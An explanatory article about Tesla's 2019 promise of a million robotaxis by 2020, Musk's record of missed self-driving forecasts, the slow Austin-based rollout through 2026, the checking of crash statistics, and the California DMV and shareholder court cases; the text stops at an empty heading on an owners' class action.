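# Tesla's 2019 robotaxi promise and the independent checking of self-driving safety statistics

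## What Tesla promised in April 2019

On 22 April 2019 Elon Musk, chief executive of the American electric-car maker Tesla, told investors in Palo Alto, California, that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Tesla had none at the time, though its cars could steer themselves on highways while an attentive driver supervised. Musk predicted that new software, sent to cars people already owned, would soon make the driver unnecessary.

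Whether a car is safe enough to drive without a human is largely a statistical question. Companies answer it with figures such as miles driven, how often a human had to take over, and crashes per million miles. Usually the company that publishes such a figure also collected the data and profits if the figure looks good. For that reason, the 2019 promise is connected to a longer argument about who should check the numbers.

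### The event

On 3 April, Tesla (2019) announced an "Autonomy Investor Day", originally scheduled for 19 April, and offered investors test drives in cars running unfinished software. The speakers were Musk, hardware chief Pete Bannon, software engineer Stuart Bowers and Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's AI work. Martin Viecha, who ran investor relations, said at the start that Tesla was holding the event because autonomous driving was the area where outside perception lagged furthest behind what he saw inside the company (Tesla, 2019).

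Some critics told reporters that the event was a distraction from Tesla's first-quarter results, which the company was about to publish. The results turned out to include a net loss of $702 million. Tesla's shares fell 3.9 per cent on the day of the event (Reisinger, 2019, *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*).

Tesla webcast the whole presentation. Journalists transcribed parts of it live, and their transcripts differ in a few places, with one important difference.

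### What the cars could do

Engineers describe automated driving on a six-level scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but a human must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions, but a human must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no human help within stated limits, such as one city or dry weather, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere a human could drive.

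Tesla sold an older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and a more capable and more expensive one, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Autopilot was intended mainly for highways, and Fortune (2016) placed it at Level 2. Despite its name, FSD also needed an attentive driver. CBS News' *Amid Skepticism, Tesla Gears Up For Fully Self-Driving Cars In 2020* (2019) reported that in April 2019 FSD offered automatic driving from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp, including lane changes, and that Tesla was promising on its website that FSD would handle traffic lights, stop signs and city streets later that year.

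Musk was therefore forecasting a jump from Level 2 to something like Level 5, skipping Level 4. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, kept its cars inside a geofence, a boundary on the map that the system will not cross. Musk dismissed this approach, saying, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving," as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019).

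### The three-step timetable

According to New Atlas's transcript, Tesla said it would be "feature complete" in self-driving by the end of 2019. Around the second quarter of 2020, it would be confident enough, "from our standpoint", to say that the person in the car need not pay attention. Toward the end of 2020, it would win regulatory approval in at least some jurisdictions.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, written by a former programmer, warned on the day of the event that "feature complete" means only that the software contains every intended function, and that it may still be far from finished. Musk later described the milestone in similarly limited terms. By October 2019 he was saying that the feature-complete version would probably reach only early-access customers by year's end, according to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla Will Roll Out Full Self Driving, + Q3 Safety Update* (2019).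 On an earnings call covered in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk*, he said the car would have some chance of getting from home to work without the driver intervening, and that feature complete "doesn't mean features are working well". A car that completed one commute in ten without intervention would meet that definition, so reaching the milestone would be almost no evidence of safety.

Tesla itself would judge whether it had met the mid-2020 milestone, the most important one in Musk's timetable. The timetable included no crash rate or distance between interventions that would show when a car was good enough to leave unwatched. Outsiders would be involved only at the end, when Tesla had to convince regulators.

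### A million of what?

People who quote the "million robotaxis" often run together three claims that Musk made on the same afternoon.

The most modest promise concerned hardware and did not require the software to work. Musk said that in a year Tesla would have over a million cars with the "full self-driving computer, hardware, everything", as quoted by both New Atlas and CleanTechnica. This was close to a production forecast. Musk expected 500,000 cars with the full set of eight cameras to be on the road by the end of June 2019, and Tesla (2019) told shareholders that week that it would very likely be able to build over 500,000 more in the following twelve months, which would bring the total to a million by mid-2020. But most of the first 500,000 cars would need a replacement computer, because Tesla had started installing the new one in the Model S and X only about a month before the event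 and in the Model 3 about ten days before.

The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes Musk as promising a million cars with "full self-driving, software… everything". Either he worded the remark differently on two occasions or somebody misheard him. The one-word change turns a statement about factory output into a claim that a problem in artificial intelligence is solved.

Musk did make the software claim elsewhere in the presentation. Jalopnik's *All the Big Claims Elon Musk Made About Tesla's Autonomous Driving Plans* (2019) quotes him as saying that by the middle of 2020 over a million Teslas would have the hardware, be feature complete, and be so reliable that in Tesla's view "no one needs to pay attention".

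Musk then said that in a year, "maybe a year and three months, but next year for sure", there would be over a million robotaxis on the road. A year and three months from the event was July 2020, and "next year for sure" meant by the end of December 2020. The earlier date fits badly with his own timetable, in which the first regulatory approvals would come only toward the end of 2020. The date and the timetable are consistent if "robotaxi" means a car able to do the job, whether or not regulators have approved it, but then the robotaxi claim amounts to his earlier claim about the software.

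Two days later, Musk made the promise even less clear. On the call recorded in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), he said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020 "with the hardware necessary" to drive themselves. Taken literally, this meant a car could count as a robotaxi because it had the right computer, even with a human still at the wheel. Most listeners in April 2019 had surely understood the promise to mean a million cars that could earn fares by themselves.

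Musk said that Tesla would not have regulatory approval everywhere but was confident of having it somewhere. CBS News noted in *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019) that he did not say where, under what rules, or how far any application had got. California, Tesla's largest US market, required a permit and proof that the cars could drive safely on public roads without a human driver. Most other states had no such requirement, CBS News reported, and experts said that no federal law required advance approval for a car that met the ordinary safety standards, as Teslas did. If the cars had been ready in mid-2020, Tesla could therefore have operated them in some states. Regulation could explain a service that started in only a few states, but it is a poor explanation for having no service at all.

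### Why Tesla thought it could be done

Tesla began its case for robotaxis with a chip of its own design, which had replaced Nvidia's processors. It said the new computer could handle 2,300 images a second, about 21 times as many as the old one. Each computer held two of the chips so that the car could keep driving if one failed. Musk said the car could also keep driving if cameras or power circuits failed, in remarks quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2019).

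The sensors were eight cameras, twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors and a radar. Nearly every competitor also used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and detailed three-dimensional maps of the streets. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". He argued that a car needs software to interpret its surroundings with or without lidar, and that once software can do this well from camera images, lidar is an expensive and unnecessary part. Software can estimate depth from images by comparing the views from several cameras, tracking how objects shift as the car moves, and using cues such as the way parallel lines converge.

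Amnon Shashua, who ran the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, told CBS News that a car with cameras all round and a forward radar could drive itself without lidar, but less safely than a person. Careful humans can go 10 million hours without a mistake that leads to a fatal crash, and in his view a car without fully redundant sensors could not match them. If that is where he and Musk disagreed, a smooth test drive cannot settle the matter, because both would have expected the drive to go well.

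Tesla's other advantage was its customers' cars. The company said that more than 400,000 of them had helped to train its software, and Musk said they did so "whether Autopilot is on or off". According to a summary by InsideEVs, Karpathy has described the method as a loop in which engineers assemble a set of examples, train a neural network (software that learns patterns from data) on them, install it in cars, look for cases where it fails, and add those cases to the examples. Rivals with a few hundred test cars relied more on simulated driving. "In simulation, you're fundamentally grading your own homework," Musk said. He thought simulation could never capture the strangeness of real roads, because its builders can include only what they have already thought of.

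Part of the loop is shadow mode, in which new software runs in a customer's car without controlling it while Tesla compares the software's choices with the driver's. At the investor day, Karpathy gave the example of predicting when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla trained the network to do this, ran it in shadow mode across the fleet, and let it influence how the cars drove about three months before the investor day. In its letter for the following quarter, Tesla (2019) said it was testing the software's response to stop signs and traffic lights in the same way, over tens of millions of instances.

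Shadow mode is a safe and inexpensive way to find mistakes. It works very well for predictions such as "that car will cut in", because the outcome is visible a few seconds later. It gives weaker evidence of how well the software drives, because the software's decisions are never carried out. If the software would have braked late, the human has already braked, and nobody sees what the late braking would have led to. Disagreement with the driver is also ambiguous, since the driver may be wrong.

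Finally, Tesla could send new software to its cars over the internet, and Musk said that the hardware had been robotaxi-ready in its basic design since October 2016. "The fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update," he told the audience. Competitors would have to build a robotaxi fleet car by car, whereas Tesla had been selling the cars for its fleet to the public for years. This made a million robotaxis within fifteen months conceivable, but only if the software was ready. Musk argued that the software was improving exponentially because the data from the fleet was growing exponentially. The fleet's growth was a matter of record, but he was only hoping that errors would fall at a matching pace and reach a safe level by a particular quarter. He conceded that "sometimes I am not on time," and he had voiced the same hope before, with earlier dates that passed.

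### What owners would earn

The plan was a cross between Uber and Airbnb. Owners would use an app to add their cars to a "Tesla Network" and remove them whenever they wanted, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30 per cent of the revenue. Where too few owners signed up, Tesla would run its own cars, including Model 3s returned at the end of leases, which customers would not have the option to buy. Musk estimated that a private car is used for 10 to 12 hours a week and that a self-driving one might be used for 55 to 60, making it about five times as useful.

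Tesla's slides gave a gross profit of $30,000 per car per year. Over a working life of 11 years, that comes to the $330,000 reported in The Drive's *Tesla Network Promises One Million Robotaxis on the Road by 2020*. CBS News treated the $30,000 as the owner's income, but Reisinger treated it as the total for the owner and Tesla, which would leave the owner $21,000 after a 30 per cent commission. On his reading, the owner would get less than that, because Tesla's commission would come out of revenue, which is larger than profit. By the earnings call, Musk was giving a range of $10,000 to $30,000, perhaps more in some cases.

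It is hard to know how seriously to take any of these figures. When asked about some of them, Musk said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to a reporter's note that The Truth About Cars reproduced. Yet he also said it was "financially insane" to buy anything other than a Tesla.

### What it would take to check

One figure that comes up whenever a company says its cars are ready is the number of disengagements, the times when the system or a human switches off automated driving during a drive. The CleanTechnica writer expected Tesla to study each disengagement and remove its cause until hardly any were left, at which point the system would in theory be ready.

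The other is the crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of driving over which crashes could have happened:

crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven

Suppose a system has 20 crashes in 40 million miles, a rate of 0.5 per million miles. If the company fails to learn of half the crashes, the published rate falls to 0.25. If it learns of every crash but also counts another 40 million miles that humans drove, the rate again falls to 0.25. The car is no safer in either case, but a reader who sees only the rate cannot tell. For the rate to be reliable, the crash count and the mileage must both be accurate and cover the same driving. The company has to decide, for instance, whether to attribute a crash to the system if the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact.

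On the earnings call, Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas recalled Musk telling him two days earlier that Autopilot was something like twice as safe as normal driving. That comparison depends on four numbers, a crash count and a mileage each for Autopilot and for human drivers, which makes it harder to check than a single crash rate. Jonas noted that Tesla had an enormous amount of data and asked when it would let a regulator or an insurance institute validate the claim. Musk declined, saying people would mine the details to turn a positive into a negative. He said Tesla would keep reporting its numbers at a "broad stroke level", though it gave insurance companies more detail to help them set their rates.

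## How the forecast was judged and what happened

Anyone could check the robotaxi forecast without Tesla's data, because Musk had given a number, one million, and a date, July 2020 or at the latest December 2020. The only difficulty was deciding which cars to count, since he had described a robotaxi in more than one way.

Investors in April 2019 could not wait, but they did have a track record to go on.

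### Musk's earlier predictions

Musk made at least fifteen dated predictions about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and February 2019.

| Made | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Cars drive 90 per cent of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| Jun 2014 | Highway on-ramp to exit without touching the controls | Mid-2015 | Missed |
| Oct 2014 | Autopilot handles 90 per cent of miles, including highways | 2015 | Partly met |
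| Oct 2014 | Fall asleep in the car and wake at the destination | 2023 | Missed |
| Oct 2015 | Full autonomy | 2018 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Jan 2016 | Owners summon a car from across the country | Start of 2018 | Missed |
| Jun 2016 | Complete autonomy, with regulators needing at least a year more | Mid-2018 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | Demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
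| Apr 2017 | Drive from California to New York, no controls touched | End of 2017 | Missed |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel | 2019 | Missed |
| Feb 2018 | Coast-to-coast drive | Aug 2018 | Missed |
| Mar 2018 | Self-driving in all modes of driving | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving | 2019 | Missed |
| Feb 2019 | "Feature complete", with whole trips free of interventions | End of 2019 | Missed |

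Ten of the fifteen had come due by the investor day. Tesla had partly met one, by releasing Autopilot for highways in October 2015, and had missed the other nine. Those nine misses are weaker evidence than they look, because one long delay in solving the same software problem was enough to cause most of them.

In December 2015, Musk thought complete autonomy was about two years away. Seventeen months later, in May 2017, he thought drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. Had the project been on schedule, the time remaining would have fallen by seventeen months. His most cautious forecast, made in October 2014, gave 2023 as the date. It turned out to be the closest to the truth, but he abandoned it within a year.

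### What experts said in 2019

Steven Shladover, a retired research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on automated driving for 45 years. "It's all hype," he said before the investor day, in Transport Topics' *Tesla Gears Up for Driverless Cars in 2020 Amid Skepticism*. He said the technology did not exist at Tesla or anywhere else. Waymo's experience supported him. The year before, it had backed away from a pledge to run its Phoenix service without backup drivers, even though its cars had lidar and detailed maps.

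Phil Koopman, who teaches engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the breadth of the claim. A car that can drive itself anywhere has to handle every situation, and he asked what a Tesla would do if a truck threw dirty water over its cameras in a snowstorm. Other observers told Transport Topics that they were waiting for Musk to define self-driving, show where and in what conditions the cars could drive themselves, and produce data comparing them with human drivers. They also wanted to know whether any outside group or government agency had reviewed the system.

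Koopman's colleague Raj Rajkumar was blunter after the event. He told the Associated Press that the plan was "a pipe dream" and predicted that people would die, because "in the real world, crazy things happen". The Christian Science Monitor ran the report as *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*. Musk had conceded only a slight chance of some "fender benders", and had indicated that Tesla would be liable for accidents its software caused.

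Tesla's shares fell that day. Analysts were already expecting a loss of about $305 million in the quarterly results due two days later, so nobody can separate the effect of that expectation from investors' reaction to the robotaxi plan.

Industry analysts had more specific objections. Sam Abuelsamid of Navigant Research told Design News (2019) that "Game of Thrones has more reality than this". Mike Ramsey of Gartner pointed out that a million robotaxis would require every car Tesla had ever made plus very high production from then on, and that the early cars had nothing close to the equipment needed. He also thought powerful processors, cameras and radar would not be enough without backup systems to take over when something failed.

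Ramsey could have criticized the number more strongly. Even on Tesla's own production forecast, a million working robotaxis in 2020 would have required most of the suitable Teslas in the world, including cars whose owners did not want strangers in them and cars in countries where no regulator had approved driverless operation. Tesla therefore could not have had a million cars earning fares that year, even if the software had been ready on time.

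Meanwhile, other companies were lowering their expectations. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019 that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had already questioned whether Level 5 was possible.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted Musk's forecast and made one that could be scored against it. In a tweet that he reproduced in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019, he proposed counting the Tesla taxis that met three conditions on 31 December 2020: they had no human safety driver, members of the public could choose a destination and pay, and they ran on ordinary streets among ordinary traffic. He predicted zero. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies and usually an enthusiast, replied that if there were a million he would eat them.

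A reader offered Brooks a ride on a Massachusetts highway to show how good Autopilot had become. Brooks answered that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". A car can handle thousands of ordinary miles and still fail in a rare situation, and a driverless car has to handle both.

Whitney Tilson, a former hedge-fund manager, offered to bet $10,000 against anyone who believed that Tesla would reach Level 5 in 2019, and the same sum against anyone who believed it would have a robotaxi fleet by 2020, according to International Business Times. His evidence was a video in which, he said, the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot had to intervene dozens of times. This evidence was thin, because Autopilot was not the software Musk was promising, and Tilson had made his name betting that shares in companies such as Tesla would fall. His 2019 bet was also easier to win than it looked,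 since Musk's milestone for that year, "feature complete", was a much weaker claim than Level 5.

In July 2019, The Washington Post published the broadest survey of opinion, *Tesla races to deliver fully self-driving cars as soon as this year*. Its reporters interviewed a dozen transportation officials and executives, including current and former safety regulators, leaders of safety groups, car-industry executives and Tesla's competitors. They feared crashes, lawsuits and public confusion, and the former regulators, unlike the competitors, had no obvious interest in saying so. A former senior official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, worried that deaths in Teslas would provoke a "knee-jerk reaction" from policymakers that would also hurt more careful companies.

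The same article reported that Tesla was not among the fifteen companies that had published the voluntary safety assessments NHTSA collected, and was still declining to release the detailed data behind its safety claims for Autopilot. Only Tesla knew how often its unreleased software failed, so the experts judged the forecast from Musk's record, the state of the field and the behaviour of cars already on sale.

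### The case for believing Musk

Musk's supporters had a serious argument based on Tesla's driving data. Musk told investors that Tesla collected "one hundred times more miles per day than anyone else". A commenter on Brooks's blog asked whether Brooks had ever had so much real-world driving data and, if not, how he could know what it would make possible. Brooks replied that this was not the point of his post. The question was still fair, because Shladover's 45 years of experience came from systems that had learned from much less driving, or had not learned at all.

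Experts had also recently been too pessimistic about AI. Another of Brooks's readers recalled that in 2014 specialists thought it would be at least ten years before a computer could beat the best players at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Musk was not alone in expecting driverless cars soon. Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before founding Aurora, as saying that driverless cars would spread over 30 to 50 years. A reader pointed out that Urmson had also spoken of a start in 2020 or 2021 and tens of thousands of vehicles within about five years. Brooks replied that such early services would run only in limited areas. That was a good answer to a claim about Level 5, but a fleet of that size would still have changed how people in some cities travelled.

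Musk had a record of doing things that others called impossible. His admirers cited the Model S, the Model 3, Autopilot and the rockets built by his other company, SpaceX. He admitted to being late, and International Business Times reported that he insisted he got the job done in the end.

These are good reasons to think that Tesla might eventually succeed, but none of them shows when. A company can have more data than all its rivals combined and still not know how much it needs. Even someone persuaded by all of these reasons should still have doubted that the robotaxis would arrive in fifteen months.

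### From zero to a dozen cars

The first deadline was the end of 2019, for "feature complete" software. On 22 December Musk apologised for a delayed update, tweeting, "Sorry, it's been a bit of a struggle." Mind Matters News' *2019 AI Hype Countdown #1* quoted the tweet and suggested a motive for the promises: Tesla had never made a yearly profit and depended on raising capital, which big claims about self-driving helped it do. Tesla raised money in 2019 while talking about a million robotaxis. The need for capital gave Musk a reason to exaggerate, but it does not show that he disbelieved what he said.

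In April 2020 Musk said the robotaxi software was "still looking good for this year". In July 2020, the month of the original deadline, Tesla had no robotaxis, but Musk was confident that the basic functions of Level 5 would be complete by December. In October Tesla released a test version of FSD to a small group of owners, who had to supervise it. Tesla still had no robotaxis on 31 December, as Brooks had predicted.

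Musk later made similar forecasts, expecting Teslas to drive themselves better than a human, or with full autonomy, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In July 2023 he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," and that year's forecast proved wrong.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that the service started with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, an employee who could intervene while the system drove. The monitors sat in the front passenger seat, and Reuters reported that others watched remotely and could take over. A month after the launch, Fortune (2025) put Tesla's total unsupervised miles at zero, compared with 100 million for Waymo.

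That July, Musk also said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of 2025, subject to regulatory approval. Early in 2026, Carscoops (2026) noted that the robotaxi service was still limited to Austin. Tesla also ran a ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with human drivers.

### The fleet in 2026

In January 2026 Tesla began running some of the Austin cars without a monitor on board. These were the first Tesla taxis to meet Brooks's conditions, if one ignores the staff watching remotely. That month Musk said Tesla had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the Bay Area and that he expected the number to double every month. Reuters called the figure false because the Bay Area cars had human drivers. The growth forecast was no better, since 500 cars doubling monthly would have become 512,000 by November.

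Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston in April. The next month, Reuters cited a slide presentation by city officials showing that Austin had only about 50 robotaxis, some still with monitors. Its reporters found long waits in both new cities. On three rides in Dallas, the car dropped its passenger about a fifteen-minute walk from a destination inside the advertised area.

The service grew much faster after that, expanding to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. That month, Compton (2026) reported the company's mileage to date in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Musk had said at the 2019 investor day that Tesla would be making such cars within three years, but it took about seven. The service expanded to Fort Worth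 and San Antonio in November, and the Cybercab reached Dallas on 19 November.

The current size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet depends on what one counts. The largest figure comes from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' register of vehicles authorised to drive without a human. On 17 November it listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site cautioned that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. By 4 December the Tesla total had risen to 1,958, including 1,224 Cybercabs.

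*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the register in late November. Riders can miss working cars, so at least 518 had appeared on the road, but we can't tell from this count how many were in service on a given day. The gap can be far wider over a short period. In September, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported just eight active cars over seven days, when Tesla had several hundred on the register.

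Mileage gives another way to estimate the working fleet. In their best week up to mid-October, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a monitor aboard, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). If each car drove 200 miles a day, which is only a guess, that would take about 400 cars. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, seven times Tesla's best week.

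*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, 2 December 2026) cites the latest estimate for the whole fleet, which is more than 1,300 vehicles. The estimate comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with reports from riders. Nearly six years after the later of Musk's two deadlines, even the register's higher figure of 1,958 is about 0.2 per cent of a million.

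### Was the forecast late or wrong?

Driverless Teslas now carry paying passengers in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, so the goal was not impossible, and some sceptics in 2019 were too certain. Tesla's robotaxis have no lidar, although Ken Washington, then Ford's chief technical officer, had said that vehicles without lidar and a three-dimensional map "are not self-driving vehicles". Shladover was right to say only that the technology did not yet exist.

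Musk's defenders can reasonably say that he was late, not wrong, about the basic idea of a Tesla that drives passengers by itself. But he also forecast a date, and investors and car buyers can't plan around a date if missing it never counts as being wrong. In April 2019 he allowed between 15 and 20 months. The first rides without a monitor came after 81 months, four to five times as long, and involved a handful of cars. Tesla still does not have a million robotaxis in operation, and its shareholders treat that as a distant goal. According to Kothari, it is one of the targets in the pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, that they approved for Musk in November 2025.

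Tesla's service also differs from the one Musk described. He had dismissed geofenced services as not real self-driving, but Tesla's robotaxis operate within marked areas of particular cities, which makes them Level 4. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla spent months filming streets in the service area before the Austin launch, and that staff labelled the footage by hand to train the software on local hazards. Musk had criticised Waymo for similar laborious preparation.

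The million robotaxis were supposed to come from customers' cars, but as of December 2026 owners still cannot add theirs to the service. In July 2025 Musk was confident that owners could do this in 2026, but in October 2026 Tesla was giving the date as 2027. Without those cars, Tesla has to build its fleet one vehicle at a time, as its competitors do.

The forecast came true only if it is read as a claim about hardware, so that any car with the right computer counts as a robotaxi. By that standard, the dozen cars that Tesla launched with ceremony in Austin would have been irrelevant to whether it came true.

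### Did regulators cause the delay?

Musk often named regulators as the remaining obstacle. In June 2016 he thought they would need at least a year after the technology was ready, and in April 2020 he called their approval "the big unknown".

California, with its stricter rules, is the best place to test this explanation. In July 2019, according to The Washington Post, Tesla was registered there to test cars with a human backup driver. It told the state that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on public roads in 2018, while Waymo reported 1.2 million miles. In May 2026, seven years after the promise, Tesla's Bay Area service was still running under a permit typically used by chauffeurs, which Reuters reported requires a human driver. By then Waymo, under the same regulators, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

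The explanation is weaker still in Texas. Most states had no requirement like California's in 2019, and the officials and executives who spoke to The Washington Post were worried because nobody could stop Tesla from going ahead. Yet Tesla did not open a service in Texas until 2025, and even then it put safety monitors in the cars. Shortly before the launch, Musk said the date might move because Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety", and he did not mention a missing permit.

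Regulators may matter more from now on, because a car without a steering wheel raises questions under federal safety standards that a Model Y does not. NHTSA has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified the Cybercab (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Tesla asked for more time and received a 30-day extension to 30 October. The Cybercab was already carrying paying passengers while the agency waited for Tesla's answers.

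## What courts and regulators decided about the promises

To win a case over Tesla's promises, a regulator, investor or car owner has to show that a particular statement misled people, because missing a deadline is not illegal. Lawsuits can bring out evidence that a company would not volunteer, since witnesses testify under oath and each side can demand the other's internal documents. They can also produce a ruling from a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome, though many cases end before that point.

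### Facts, forecasts and sales talk

How a court treats a company's statement depends heavily on what kind of statement it is. Musk claimed in 2019 that Tesla's cars already had the hardware they needed to be robotaxis. This was a statement of present fact, so a court can check it against the cars.

Elon Musk's promise of a million robotaxis was a forecast, and a forecast is not fraudulent just because it fails. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion given to investors can be unlawful if the speaker does not honestly believe it, if it contains an untrue fact, or if the speaker leaves out something about its basis that would change how a reasonable investor understood it.

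Elon Musk said that buying a car other than a Tesla would be "financially insane." Lawyers would probably call that puffery, a generally lawful kind of sales talk so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it.

Consumer law cases mostly depend on how an ordinary buyer would understand a promise, whereas investors who allege fraud must also show the speaker's state of mind.

### The California marketing case

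In May 2018 two American non-profits, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate how Tesla marketed Autopilot. They made a similar request to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Neither agency acted, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019), a second letter to the DMV sent three months after the robotaxi promise.

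The letter's best evidence was an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of more than 2,000 drivers about what they thought was safe while a Level 2 system was on. When the system was called "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel. For every other name in the survey, the figure was 33 per cent or less.

The DMV began investigating in 2021 and filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. The agency explained in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

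Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). WardsAuto reported that Tesla also called the term "self-driving" "aspirational". Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" would take the name Full Self-Driving literally. This was close to a puffery defence, which was awkward for a company that charged thousands of dollars for the product.

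Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. She judged the marketing by what a reasonable consumer would believe, and the DMV did not have to prove that anyone had been deceived or hurt, as Attack of the Fanboy noted. Cox found that such a consumer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a human's constant attention. She called that belief technologically and legally wrong, in a passage quoted by the Daily Dot.

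Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes Cox describing the name "Full Self-Driving" as "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She judged "Autopilot" a little less harshly, finding it ambiguous in a way that misled people. Tesla argued that the website sentence expressed a future intention, but Cox rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense. She did not order refunds because nobody had quantified buyers' losses.

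The DMV adopted Cox's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened her proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla replied that "not one single customer" had come forward to complain.

On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But in a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called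 It A False Advertiser*).

### The shareholders' suit

Two weeks before the DMV's decision, Tesla won a case about many of the same claims. Investors led by two Oakland County benefit funds alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them between 2019 and 2023 about how safe the technology was, what it could do and when it would be finished. A lower court dismissed the suit, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

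At that stage, a court assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. The investors had to show that Musk's statements contradicted what he knew when he made them or left out something important. They also had to show that fraudulent intent or extreme recklessness was at least as likely as any innocent explanation.

The appeals court considered eight statements about the timetable and found that at least four were clearly opinions. The investors had not alleged enough to show that Musk disbelieved those opinions, and they had not shown that the other statements were false. The court also rejected their challenge to Musk's claim that the software was "capable of zero intervention drives", because he had said he still had to intervene.

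Some of the investors' evidence came from what Tesla had told the California DMV in late 2020 and March 2021, when Musk was predicting that Teslas would drive themselves within the year. Tesla told the regulator that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", meaning he assumed the software would keep improving as it had been. It gave no clear answer on whether it could reach full autonomy by the end of the year. Extrapolation is a much weaker basis for a date than an engineering schedule, and few customers would have guessed from Musk's confident public statements that he was relying on it.

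The court was not persuaded that this was fraud. Tesla had not told the DMV that the timetable was impossible, and its remarks to the agency concerned only one feature, for driving on city streets. The remarks also came too late to show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. For the same reason, they cannot show what he believed in April 2019, although he was already citing exponential improvement in his arguments then.

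Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned, and the court thought this made an intent to deceive less likely. The investors pointed out that Musk had sold a large number of shares, but the court noted that he needed cash to buy Twitter. It also found the accounts of the investors' anonymous witnesses too vague or speculative about what Musk knew.

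The judges later refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Their ruling means that the investors lacked the evidence to reach the stage where they could have questioned Musk under oath and read Tesla's internal messages. It does not establish that Musk believed the dates he gave.

### The owners' class action

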